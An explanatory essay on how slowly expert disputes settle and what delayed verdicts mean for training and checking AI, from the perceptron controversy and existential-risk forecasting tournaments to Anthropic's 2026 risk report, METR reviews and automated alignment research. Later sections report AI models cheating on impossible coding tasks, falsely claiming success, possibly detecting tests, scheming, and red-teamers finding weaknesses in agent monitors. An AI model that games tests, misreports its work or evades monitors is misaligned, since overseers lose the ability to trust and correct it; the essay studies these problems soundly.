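There is much less reason to think the method brings a verdict sooner. Nobody has compared similar disputes with and without it, and in the projects that Isch and colleagues surveyed, hardly anyone gave up their original theory. The method may even make a simple verdict less likely, because its results often show that each side is right under different conditions. That can be a better answer, but it doesn't help anyone who has to mark one of the original claims right or wrong.

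Economists who disagree about rent caps could agree now on how to test the city council's rent forecast. They would choose the comparison cities, the way to count rental homes, and the size of difference that would prove one side wrong. The council would still have to wait ten years for the result, but both sides would have promised to accept it and would find it harder to dispute the method afterward.

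## Have disputes about AI itself been settled by time?

AI researchers have disagreed about their field since the 1950s. One of their earliest disputes was over neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. The dispute looked settled by about 1970, and the main AI laboratories regarded neural networks as a dead end in the 1970s, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

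### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the best-known early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. Supporters of the rival approach, symbolic AI, wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes how two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, set out in the 1960s to show what perceptrons couldn't do. They published their book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969.

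The simplest example is a network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and one output unit. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it switches on only when both inputs are 1. But no choice of weights and threshold will make it switch on only when exactly one input is 1. The unit has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so the threshold can't be negative. Either input alone has to switch the unit on, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The sum of the two weights then exceeds it too, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1.

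An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then sends a signal of −2 that cancels them out. Researchers had known about the problem and this solution since at least 1961.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons with one layer of adjustable connections. Each of a perceptron's fixed units takes input from part of an image, and the perceptron learns only how much weight to give each unit. It can tell whether an image has an odd or even number of black dots only if at least one unit takes input from the whole image. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs units that take input from more and more points as the image gets larger. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

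These theorems are still correct. But the book contained very little about networks with several adjustable layers, which Rosenblatt and others were already trying to develop. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and wrote that it was important to find out whether they were right.

### Seventeen years without neural networks

Many readers took Minsky and Papert's book as proof that neural networks in general were hopeless. Minsky said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had been published before the book, and that it "put a stop to those". David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, had objected to the book in 1970. He wrote that people, like perceptrons, can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an even number of dots, and that Minsky and Papert had treated a "temporary handhold" as the finished structure.

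Few researchers were left to support Rosenblatt. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of money for its network in 1966 and moved to robotics. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had tried and failed to train networks with several layers, then turned to other engineering problems. Rosenblatt couldn't get funding for the large machines he wanted, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

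Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the accepted reading of the proofs to the growing institutional power of symbolic AI. His school of sociology holds that one side's technical superiority results from the settling of a dispute and so can't be what settles it. That seems too strong in this case. Nobody in the 1960s had a reliable way to train networks with several layers, and Widrow told Olazaran that this was the main reason he had stopped working on neural networks. Researchers in 1969 therefore had good reason for doubt, even though they had no proof.

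The dispute reopened in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on back-propagation, a training method that starts from an error in the output and works backwards to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Paul Werbos had developed a similar method in the 1970s but met resistance when he suggested using it for neural networks, so the apparent settlement of the dispute probably delayed the evidence against it.

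Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that some hostility lay behind *Perceptrons*. He blamed the field's habit of looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence, which led people to read a result about one kind of network as a judgement on every kind. He pointed out that more than half of the book was about things perceptrons could do. He still thought that enthusiasts were seriously exaggerating the power of the new methods, but the success of later networks has proved him wrong.

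The dispute was closed for about 17 years without being settled. Rosenblatt's side never accepted the answer, but most of the people who disagreed had left the field by 1975, so a count of papers, grants or laboratories that year would have shown near-agreement.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Minsky and Papert set no deadline for training a useful multilayer network. Forecasts with dates are easier to check, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected a large set of them in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. Participants worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

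The table shows each group's median answers for the period to 2100. Catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the two groups differed most over AI and that few people changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the right answer. The participants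 most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations. They had mostly exchanged written comments with anonymous teammates, who could take more than a week to reply, and several lost interest. Another commenter said that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

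The experts weren't typical of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Both groups' risk estimates may also depend on how the question was worded. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when the question used percentages, but 1 in 15 million when it used odds. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording than the public, but the institute hadn't tested this.

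### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probability each group had given to the progress AI actually made. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of AI systems.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
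|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer every time. AI systems that are unexpectedly good at one of these tests tend to be good at the others, so the four results together are probably not much stronger evidence than one, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the results are independent.

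The experts did worse on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

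The scoring didn't show who was right about long-run risk, because the correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of that risk was close to zero. The participants who were most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so near-term results could do little to show which side was right. Someone surprised by the Olympiad result could accept that AI was improving faster than expected and still believe that people would keep it under control.

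Forecasters can at least learn from quick feedback about AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

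More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. As with Koch and Chalmers's bet on consciousness, somebody can grade the question on time, but the result will show only whether Bostrom thinks AGI exists.

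### Looking for an event that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Its 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, calls the two sides "concerned" and "skeptical". The concerned group's median estimate was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or something comparably bad. The sceptics' median was 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other, so the researchers looked for "cruxes", events that would change people's estimates if they happened before 2030.

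Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how high the risk would be if it happened and if it didn't. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 30% if an event happens and 10% if it doesn't, while a sceptic puts it at 2% and 0%. If both give the event a 50% chance, their current estimates are 20% and 1%, a gap of 19 percentage points. Once they know the outcome, the gap will be either 28 points or 10. The average of those is also 19, so learning the outcome doesn't narrow the gap on average.

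Now suppose the sceptic gives the event only a 10% chance. The sceptic's current estimate is then 0.2%, and the gap is 19.8 points. An outsider who thinks the chance is 30% would expect the gap to shrink to 0.3 × 28 + 0.7 × 10, or 15.4 points. As long as the concerned person remains the more worried of the two, people can expect an event to narrow the gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely it is. Few events meet that condition when the two sides have similar expectations for the period before 2030.

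One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with the concerned giving a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity and the sceptics giving 30%. "Severe harm" included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be.

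There were only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the exact figures don't tell us much about experts in general. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reports that the two sides also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The concerned group thought that building something more intelligent than people was dangerous unless shown otherwise, while the sceptics wanted strong evidence before believing predictions of an unprecedented disaster. No event before 2030 will show which starting point is right.

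A survey suggests that ignorance explains some of the disagreement among AI experts more generally. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety, and in the adversarial collaboration, weeks of reading and argument made little difference.

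### AI systems catch up with the forecasters

Time has settled many narrower questions about AI. A 2026 post from the blog Planned Obsolescence recalls past debates over whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised. People have since done all three. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it is also hard to maintain that AI systems can't do research mathematics.

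Other answers go out of date. The post describes a randomized trial by the evaluation group METR, which found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, but the design failed because programmers left the study or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI. The first result may well have been right about the tools it tested. Doctors can still use the result of the 2009 trial of compression stockings because human legs haven't changed since then. AI systems do change, so a claim about what "AI" can do needs a date and the name of a system.

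One such dispute is over whether AI can forecast as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI predictions of future events with superforecasters' results from 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median predictions of when AI would beat those results: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up already.

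AI systems had first matched the superforecasters on questions generated from datasets, where looking up many figures helps. The institute put more weight on questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual events, and an AI system had since overtaken the superforecasters on those too.

Sceptics can point to a different contest, on the forecasting site Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professional forecasters scored higher there than a team of the best AI systems in four successive quarters up to mid-2025, though one of the differences could have been chance. The current rankings still put the professionals ahead of any single AI system. Both sides have therefore replaced the original claim with narrower ones that people can check, about particular questions, opponents and dates.

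### Whether language models understand

The dispute over whether AI systems understand anything has been harder to settle, partly because people disagree about what would count as understanding. Papert noticed this in 1988, writing that people count a short flight as a flight, but "a little intelligence is counted as stupidity". His example was a network with an extra layer that had learned to recognise when exactly one of its two inputs was on. A single-layer perceptron cannot do this, but the network had needed 2,232 rounds of training, so admirers and critics could both use it as evidence for their side.

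In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. They imagined two people on separate islands who write to each other through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus that taps the cable and learns to imitate one of them. One day the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't help. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and got useless replies.

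Later models can give sensible advice about bears, so the example no longer works. Supporters of the argument can still say that the model has only learned which words go together, and that its advice is sensible because the people who wrote the training text knew about bears. Many newer models also learn from images, so they aren't a test of what a system can learn from text alone.

Some researchers on the other side now make a more specific claim, that language models build internal models of what the text describes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model usually predicted moves that were legal in the new position.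 This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the board, though it doesn't show that a chatbot has a similar model of a housing market.

Critics have become more specific too. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues reported that language models defined concepts correctly 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. For example, a model might explain a rhyme scheme and then write a poem that didn't follow it. They argued that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and that a model that misunderstands them in other ways could pass the same exam without understanding the subject. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but the argument about exams would still apply.

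Anthropic's alignment researchers have noted that even specialists who study current models closely disagree about what those models can do. But researchers can test whether a model applies a definition consistently or keeps track of a game. None of those tests would satisfy someone who agrees with the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a computer could give perfect answers in Chinese just by following rules and still not understand a word.

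## What does a delay of years do to the training and checking of AI?

Developers train AI systems partly by grading their answers, which requires some way to tell whether an answer is right. Checking a sum or a computer program takes seconds. People haven't agreed on what would count as a right answer to Searle's question about understanding. Most of the claims that people want AI to help with fall between these extremes.

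| When people can check | Example | What they are waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A proof in Lean | Nothing |
| After a known wait | A forecast of the number of rental homes in ten years | A date |
| After an unknown wait | A theory of how the brain produces consciousness | An experiment, an instrument or an idea |
| Perhaps never, as worded | The earth's speed through the ether | Terms that still mean something |

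It can be hard to tell at the time which row a claim belongs in. In 1887 the earth's speed through the ether seemed measurable, and before Bell's work the dispute over quantum mechanics seemed untestable. A claim can also belong in two rows, as the rent forecast does. The council will have its count of homes on a known date but may wait much longer for economists to agree on the cap's effect.

Developers can get by far the most training out of claims that a computer can check immediately. In reinforcement learning, a system tries a problem many times, and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. A ten-year forecast can be rewarded too, but only once, ten years later. The main problem is the wait, not the number of grades. A developer could ask for ten thousand forecasts today and grade them all in 2036, but until then would have no way to notice that the system had learned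 a bad habit.

### How many answers arrive before the next model?

A simple model shows how these waits compare with the pace of AI development. Suppose experts settle open disputes at a rate s per year and abandon the concepts in them at a rate a. The share of all disputes with a verdict by year t is then

s/(s + a) × (1 − e^(−(s + a)t)).

The part in brackets is the share of disputes that have ended, whether by verdict or abandonment, and s/(s + a) is the share of those that ended in a verdict. The table uses invented rates of 0.02 for verdicts and 0.01 for abandonment.

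| Time since the dispute began | Settled | Concept abandoned | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5% | 0.2% | 99.3% |
| 2 years | 4% | 2% | 94% |
| 10 years | 17% | 9% | 74% |
| 40 years | 47% | 23% | 30% |
| Eventually | 67% | 33% | 0% |

AI companies replace their models every few months. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and for Opus 4.7 in April, and METR published an evaluation of Opus 5.5 in September. A company that released a model every three months would release eight in the time experts took to settle 4% of the disputes, and forty in the time they took to settle 17%.

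The invented rates may be too high. They imply a verdict within 30 years on 40% of disputes, whereas Greenwald found a verdict in only one of his 13 psychology controversies. AI Impacts' curve for mathematical conjectures gives a rate of about 0.006 a year, though it describes the period before AI systems began to prove them. The model also spreads verdicts smoothly over time, while real ones can come suddenly. Geologists argued about continental drift for half a century, then mostly agreed within about five years. A developer therefore can't use an average rate to predict when a particular question will be answered.

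### Early answers are mostly easy ones

The first answers to arrive are also a biased sample. Suppose 500 questions each settle at a rate of 0.5 a year, another 500 each settle at a rate of 0.02 a year, and none are abandoned. After two years, experts have settled 316 of the quick questions and 20 of the slow ones, so 94% of the answers are to quick ones. After ten years, the share is still 85%.

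Suppose an AI system gets 95% of the quick questions right and 60% of the slow ones. After two years, it scores 93% on the questions whose answers are known, but its accuracy is about 78% on all thousand questions and about 70% on those still open. People most need to know how far to trust the system on the open questions.

A developer who knew in advance which questions were slow could score them separately. But with only 20 answers, that score would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether the next model was better.

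How long a question takes to settle can depend on its answer as well as its difficulty. The prediction that AI will beat the best human forecasters by 2030, for example, can come true in any year before the deadline but can't be shown false until the deadline has passed. Anyone who graded such predictions early would have answers only for those that had come true, so a system that always said yes would get full marks.

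### What learning theory says about delay

Computer scientists who study delayed feedback mathematically usually measure a learner's regret, which is how much worse it does in total than the best single strategy it could have stuck to from the start. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that the effect of a delay depends on the kind of problem. If outcomes follow fixed odds, the delay adds to regret. A learner whose answers arrive 24 rounds late makes about 24 more uninformed decisions, and after that the delay does little further damage.

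If the outcomes follow no fixed pattern, and an opponent might even choose them, the delay multiplies regret. A standard way to handle a 24-round delay is to run 25 copies of an ordinary learner in turn, so that one copy handles rounds 1, 26, 51 and so on. The result of a copy's last decision then arrives before its next one, but each copy learns from only a twenty-fifth of the rounds. For many learners, regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 2,500 rounds, one learner without delay would have a regret of about √2,500, or 50 units. Each of the 25 copies handles 100 rounds and has a regret of about 10 units, so the total is about 250, five times as much.

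Forecasts about society, or about AI itself, are probably closer to the harder case, because the world changes before they can be checked. METR's trial of AI tools for programmers, for example, was out of date within a year.

*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) divides regret into the part a learner would have without delay and a part that depends on how far its predictions drift while it waits for feedback. A learner that changes its predictions slowly loses less to the delay, because its current predictions are still close to the ones being corrected. AI developers can't easily keep changes that slow, because they replace the whole model several times a year. They can still ask the new model the old question, but a grade that arrives after ten years will describe a system that nobody uses any more.

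These results mostly assume that the answer will come. According to *Risk-averse learning with delayed feedback* (2024), some researchers assume that all feedback arrives before the learning period ends, or that whatever comes later is negligible. In the model above, 83% of the disputes have no verdict after ten years, and a third never get one. Advertisers have a milder version of the problem, since someone who has seen an advert may buy the product next week or never. They can use records of millions of past customers to estimate how many late buyers to expect, but nobody has records like that for expert disputes.

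### Anthropic's risk report

An AI company's judgement that its own models are safe is one of the hardest claims to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. Misalignment means that a model has goals or tendencies its developers didn't intend, and Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from it as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, points out that this is up from "very low" in the company's previous report.

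Waiting will reveal little about whether "low" was right. If the chance of a catastrophe from these models were 5% rather than 0.1%, there would still be a 95% chance that nothing happened. The absence of a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower figure by only 0.999 to 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but the purpose of the assessment is to avoid one.

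People therefore have to judge the argument instead of waiting for the outcome. Anthropic makes eight main claims in its argument. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without the company having noticed. Anthropic bases this partly on its experience with earlier models. Another is that it has considered enough of the ways in which harm could come about. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may detect that they are being tested more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

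In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment had been low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

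Anthropic and its reviewers agreed on the answer, but the reviewers didn't think Anthropic had shown it was right. The reviewers' own reason for agreeing won't last, because developers keep making models more capable. Someone who recorded only the two ratings would see a consensus and might train an AI system to treat Anthropic's argument as a good one.

The review came out on 20 October, 14 weeks after the date the report covers, and by then METR had already evaluated Opus 5.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the part of the report on AI systems that automate AI research, followed on 5 November. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. If the models had crossed it, outsiders learned of it 16 weeks late. The writer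 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought even the month between the July date and the report's publication was long at the current pace.

Faster reviews would not have removed all the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed a question about the present, how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR had extensive access to private data. The question was still fuzzy because much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

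Vague wording makes such claims even harder to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks evaluators should spend less effort verifying these statements and more producing evidence. She also doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve AI research might suddenly become much more powerful.

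Reviewers can find some problems quickly, just by reading an argument carefully. That is how METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. But even simple facts can take a long time to come to light. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for one kind of chemical and biological risk after disclosing that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. The company had the wrong answer all that time, even though whether a classifier works is about as clear-cut a question as a safety assessment contains.

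### Alignment research without safe mistakes

Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of this work themselves, with each generation helping to study the next and produce evidence on whether it is safe to release. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this plan could fail even if none of the AI systems doing the research tried to sabotage it. The paper comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

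Bowkis and colleagues argue that the programme has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Nobody can safely measure this directly, because that would mean putting the model where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use stand-in measures, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply about a more dangerous situation. That judgement is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at it. If developers train AI researchers on human approval, the AI will therefore learn to make the mistakes that people approve of.

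They concede that human scientists have often judged badly too, as when physicists believed in the ether, but note that physics progressed anyway because later experiments and theories corrected the mistakes. They think such correction works better in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics, than in psychology, and the record of both fields fits this. But alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because if an assessment is too optimistic, the company may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

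The ether example suits their argument even better than they suggest. They write that the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced physicists to abandon the idea, but physicists did so only gradually, and no experiment forced them to. The slow correction did no great harm, because nothing dangerous depended on the ether.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people would combine the evidence. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming, and a reader starts at even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1 (2^10), a probability of scheming of about 0.1%. But the papers might all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the probability of scheming is about 5%, roughly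 fifty times higher. Each paper could be correct given its assumptions, and the overall assessment could still be badly wrong. Banks made a similar mistake before 2008, when they used data from years in which house prices had only risen to estimate how many mortgages would fail together.

Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be a worse problem among AI researchers than among human ones. Copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same errors. Those errors may be unlike human ones, so reviewers may not know where to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI doing research that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model it is studying that it is being tested. AI can also produce far more papers than people have time to read.

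Current models make mistakes of this general kind. The paper cites tests from earlier in 2026 that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of them by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. Researchers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, an advantage they wouldn't have with an open research question.

One answer to this argument is that readers who know AI-generated papers contain hidden errors can give them all less weight, but this works only if they know how much less. If they counted a million papers as no more than a few thousand good ones, the programme would be slow and disappointing, but it wouldn't make anyone overconfident. Choosing how far to reduce the weight is another fuzzy judgement, though, and a company that wants to release its next model has a reason to reduce it too little.

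A better objection is that alignment researchers do get some safe chances to learn. Cotra mentions a recent wave of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, after which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. The companies had made mistakes, found out within months and changed course. But METR thought the July models were low-risk mainly because of what they couldn't do, so these lessons come from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. If stronger models fail in similar but more severe ways, experience with each generation will help researchers prepare for the next. But if their behaviour changes suddenly, as Anthropic says it might, that experience could mislead researchers, most of all when a mistake would do the most harm.

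### The wait for a scientific theory

Delay may limit what AI can do for science even when nothing dangerous is at stake. Checking a theory by experiment can take a long time, which weakens a common argument for optimism. The argument is that AI systems have become extremely good at mathematics and programming because developers could check the answers, and that science should be next because scientists can check theories by experiment. If a developer in 1543 had rewarded the theory that best predicted the planets' positions, Copernicus's theory would have received no reward, because it was no more accurate than Ptolemy's.

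The reward is still hard to define even once an experiment is possible. Le Verrier was right about one unseen planet, Neptune, and wrong about another, Vulcan, yet in 1860 he had good reasons to believe in both. A reward for theories that explain away awkward results would encourage mistakes like Vulcan, while a reward for dropping a theory at the first awkward result would have discouraged the search for Neptune. Scientists somehow balance the two, but nobody has been able to write down how, let alone turn it into a formula for training.

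On this view, a community of AI scientists would need variety more than a better reward. Some would have to work on unpopular ideas for years, as Prout's supporters did, in case one of those ideas turned out to be right. Copies of a single model that had all learned to please the same graders would be badly suited to that.

This argument is strongest for large theories, but most research is much more modest. A chemist can often find out within weeks whether a predicted reaction works. The question about the elliptic-curve seeds had been open for years, but once an AI system produced the right idea, people could check it almost immediately.

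Expert communities have also often reached the right answer before the decisive test. Most astronomers accepted by about 1700 that the earth moves, though Bessel didn't measure parallax until 1838. A developer could therefore train a system on the view experts come to hold instead of waiting for the final proof. But astronomers took a century and a half to reach that view, so this feedback can be slow too. When experts form an opinion faster, they can be wrong, as most of the audience was about the spiral nebulae in 1920. To use expert judgement as an early answer, a developer would need to know how often it is right, which means checking it against disputes that have since ended.

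### Judging research before the verdict

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues about judging alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he separates empirical work, which relies on experiments, from conceptual work, which relies mainly on argument. He thinks people can evaluate much empirical work about as well as they evaluate research in other sciences. He is less confident about conceptual work, where experts have neither experiments nor proofs to settle their disagreements.

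Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that the two are hard to separate. Someone who tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose what to look for, build a realistic situation and interpret the model's response. The experiment may produce a clear number, but these choices determine whether that number is relevant to safety.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, has argued since 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. If so, people may be able to supervise AI systems that do research they couldn't do themselves. The principle holds in much of ordinary life. For example, people who could never build a phone can tell a good one from a bad one. It also holds for 3-SAT, the problem with the switches, where finding a setting that satisfies every rule can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed setting against the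 rules.

In the same problem, the principle helps less when somebody claims that no setting satisfies the rules, because there may be nothing short to check. Safety claims often take this form, such as the claim that a model has no dangerous tendency that researchers have missed. Recognising such a tendency when someone points it out is much easier than confirming that none exists. Even an argument written out in full can be very hard to evaluate. Mathematicians have disagreed since 2012 over whether Mochizuki proved the abc conjecture.

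How far Carlsmith and Leike are right therefore depends on the claim. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week test at OpenAI, reported in October, also found new weaknesses. Whether somebody can get past a monitor is an important safety question, and in both cases the testers had an answer before the next model came out. But a three-week test could not have shown that Anthropic had considered enough of the ways its models might cause harm.

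## Can AI judgement be tested on disputes that are already settled?

Testers can check an AI system's judgement without waiting years by using disputes that have already ended. They can give the system the evidence experts had at some earlier date, ask how likely each side is to win, and compare the answer with what experts later concluded. Investors do much the same when they backtest trading strategies on old prices.

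For example, an AI system could be given only the evidence on ulcers available at the end of 1988, including Palmer's failure to find the bacteria and the first large treatment trial, which favoured them as the cause. It would then estimate the probability that specialists would accept by the end of 1995 that bacteria cause most ulcers. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Specialists did accept it, so an estimate of 70% would score (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If they hadn't, it would score 0.7², or 0.49. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

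The Brier score, where lower is better, gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Saying 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.25.

One dispute shows very little about a system's judgement. If in 1860 the same system had given Vulcan an 80% chance of existing, it would have scored 0.64, even though Le Verrier's success in predicting Neptune made that a sensible forecast. If a system always assigns 70% and is right 70% of the time, it takes about 84 disputes to clearly distinguish its average score of 0.21 from the 0.25 it would get by always assigning 50%.

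The 0.25 benchmark can also be too easy to beat. Between 1998 and 2002, 9% of updated Cochrane reviews changed their conclusion. A system that gave every review a 9% chance of changing would have scored about 0.08 without reading any of them. A tester should therefore compare a system with the best simple rule for the same questions.

### Proof of Time

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) is the closest thing to a large backtest of scientific judgement. It tested eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The models received information from before January 2025 and answered questions about events later that year, though GPT-5.2 had a later cutoff because its training data ran to August 2025. They had no internet access, but in some runs they could use tools to search and analyse the files they were given.

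| Subject | What the AI had to predict | Effect of tools on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which of four papers would be cited most, their order, or a rough number | Up by about 10 points |
| Awards | Which of four tiers a conference would put a paper in | Little change |
| Researchers' agendas | A professor's next field, or which new paper was theirs | From near zero to about two thirds |
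| Benchmark progress | A model's score on a standard test, to within 20 points | High with or without tools |

With tools, detailed instructions and up to 50 steps, overall accuracy ranged from 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Awards were among the hardest to predict. The best model placed 34% of the 2025 papers in the right tier, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

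The evidence wasn't completely frozen, because the citation counts for older papers dated from October 2025. The forecasts also looked less than a year ahead, while most of the disputes in the historical record lasted far longer.

### Truth or attention

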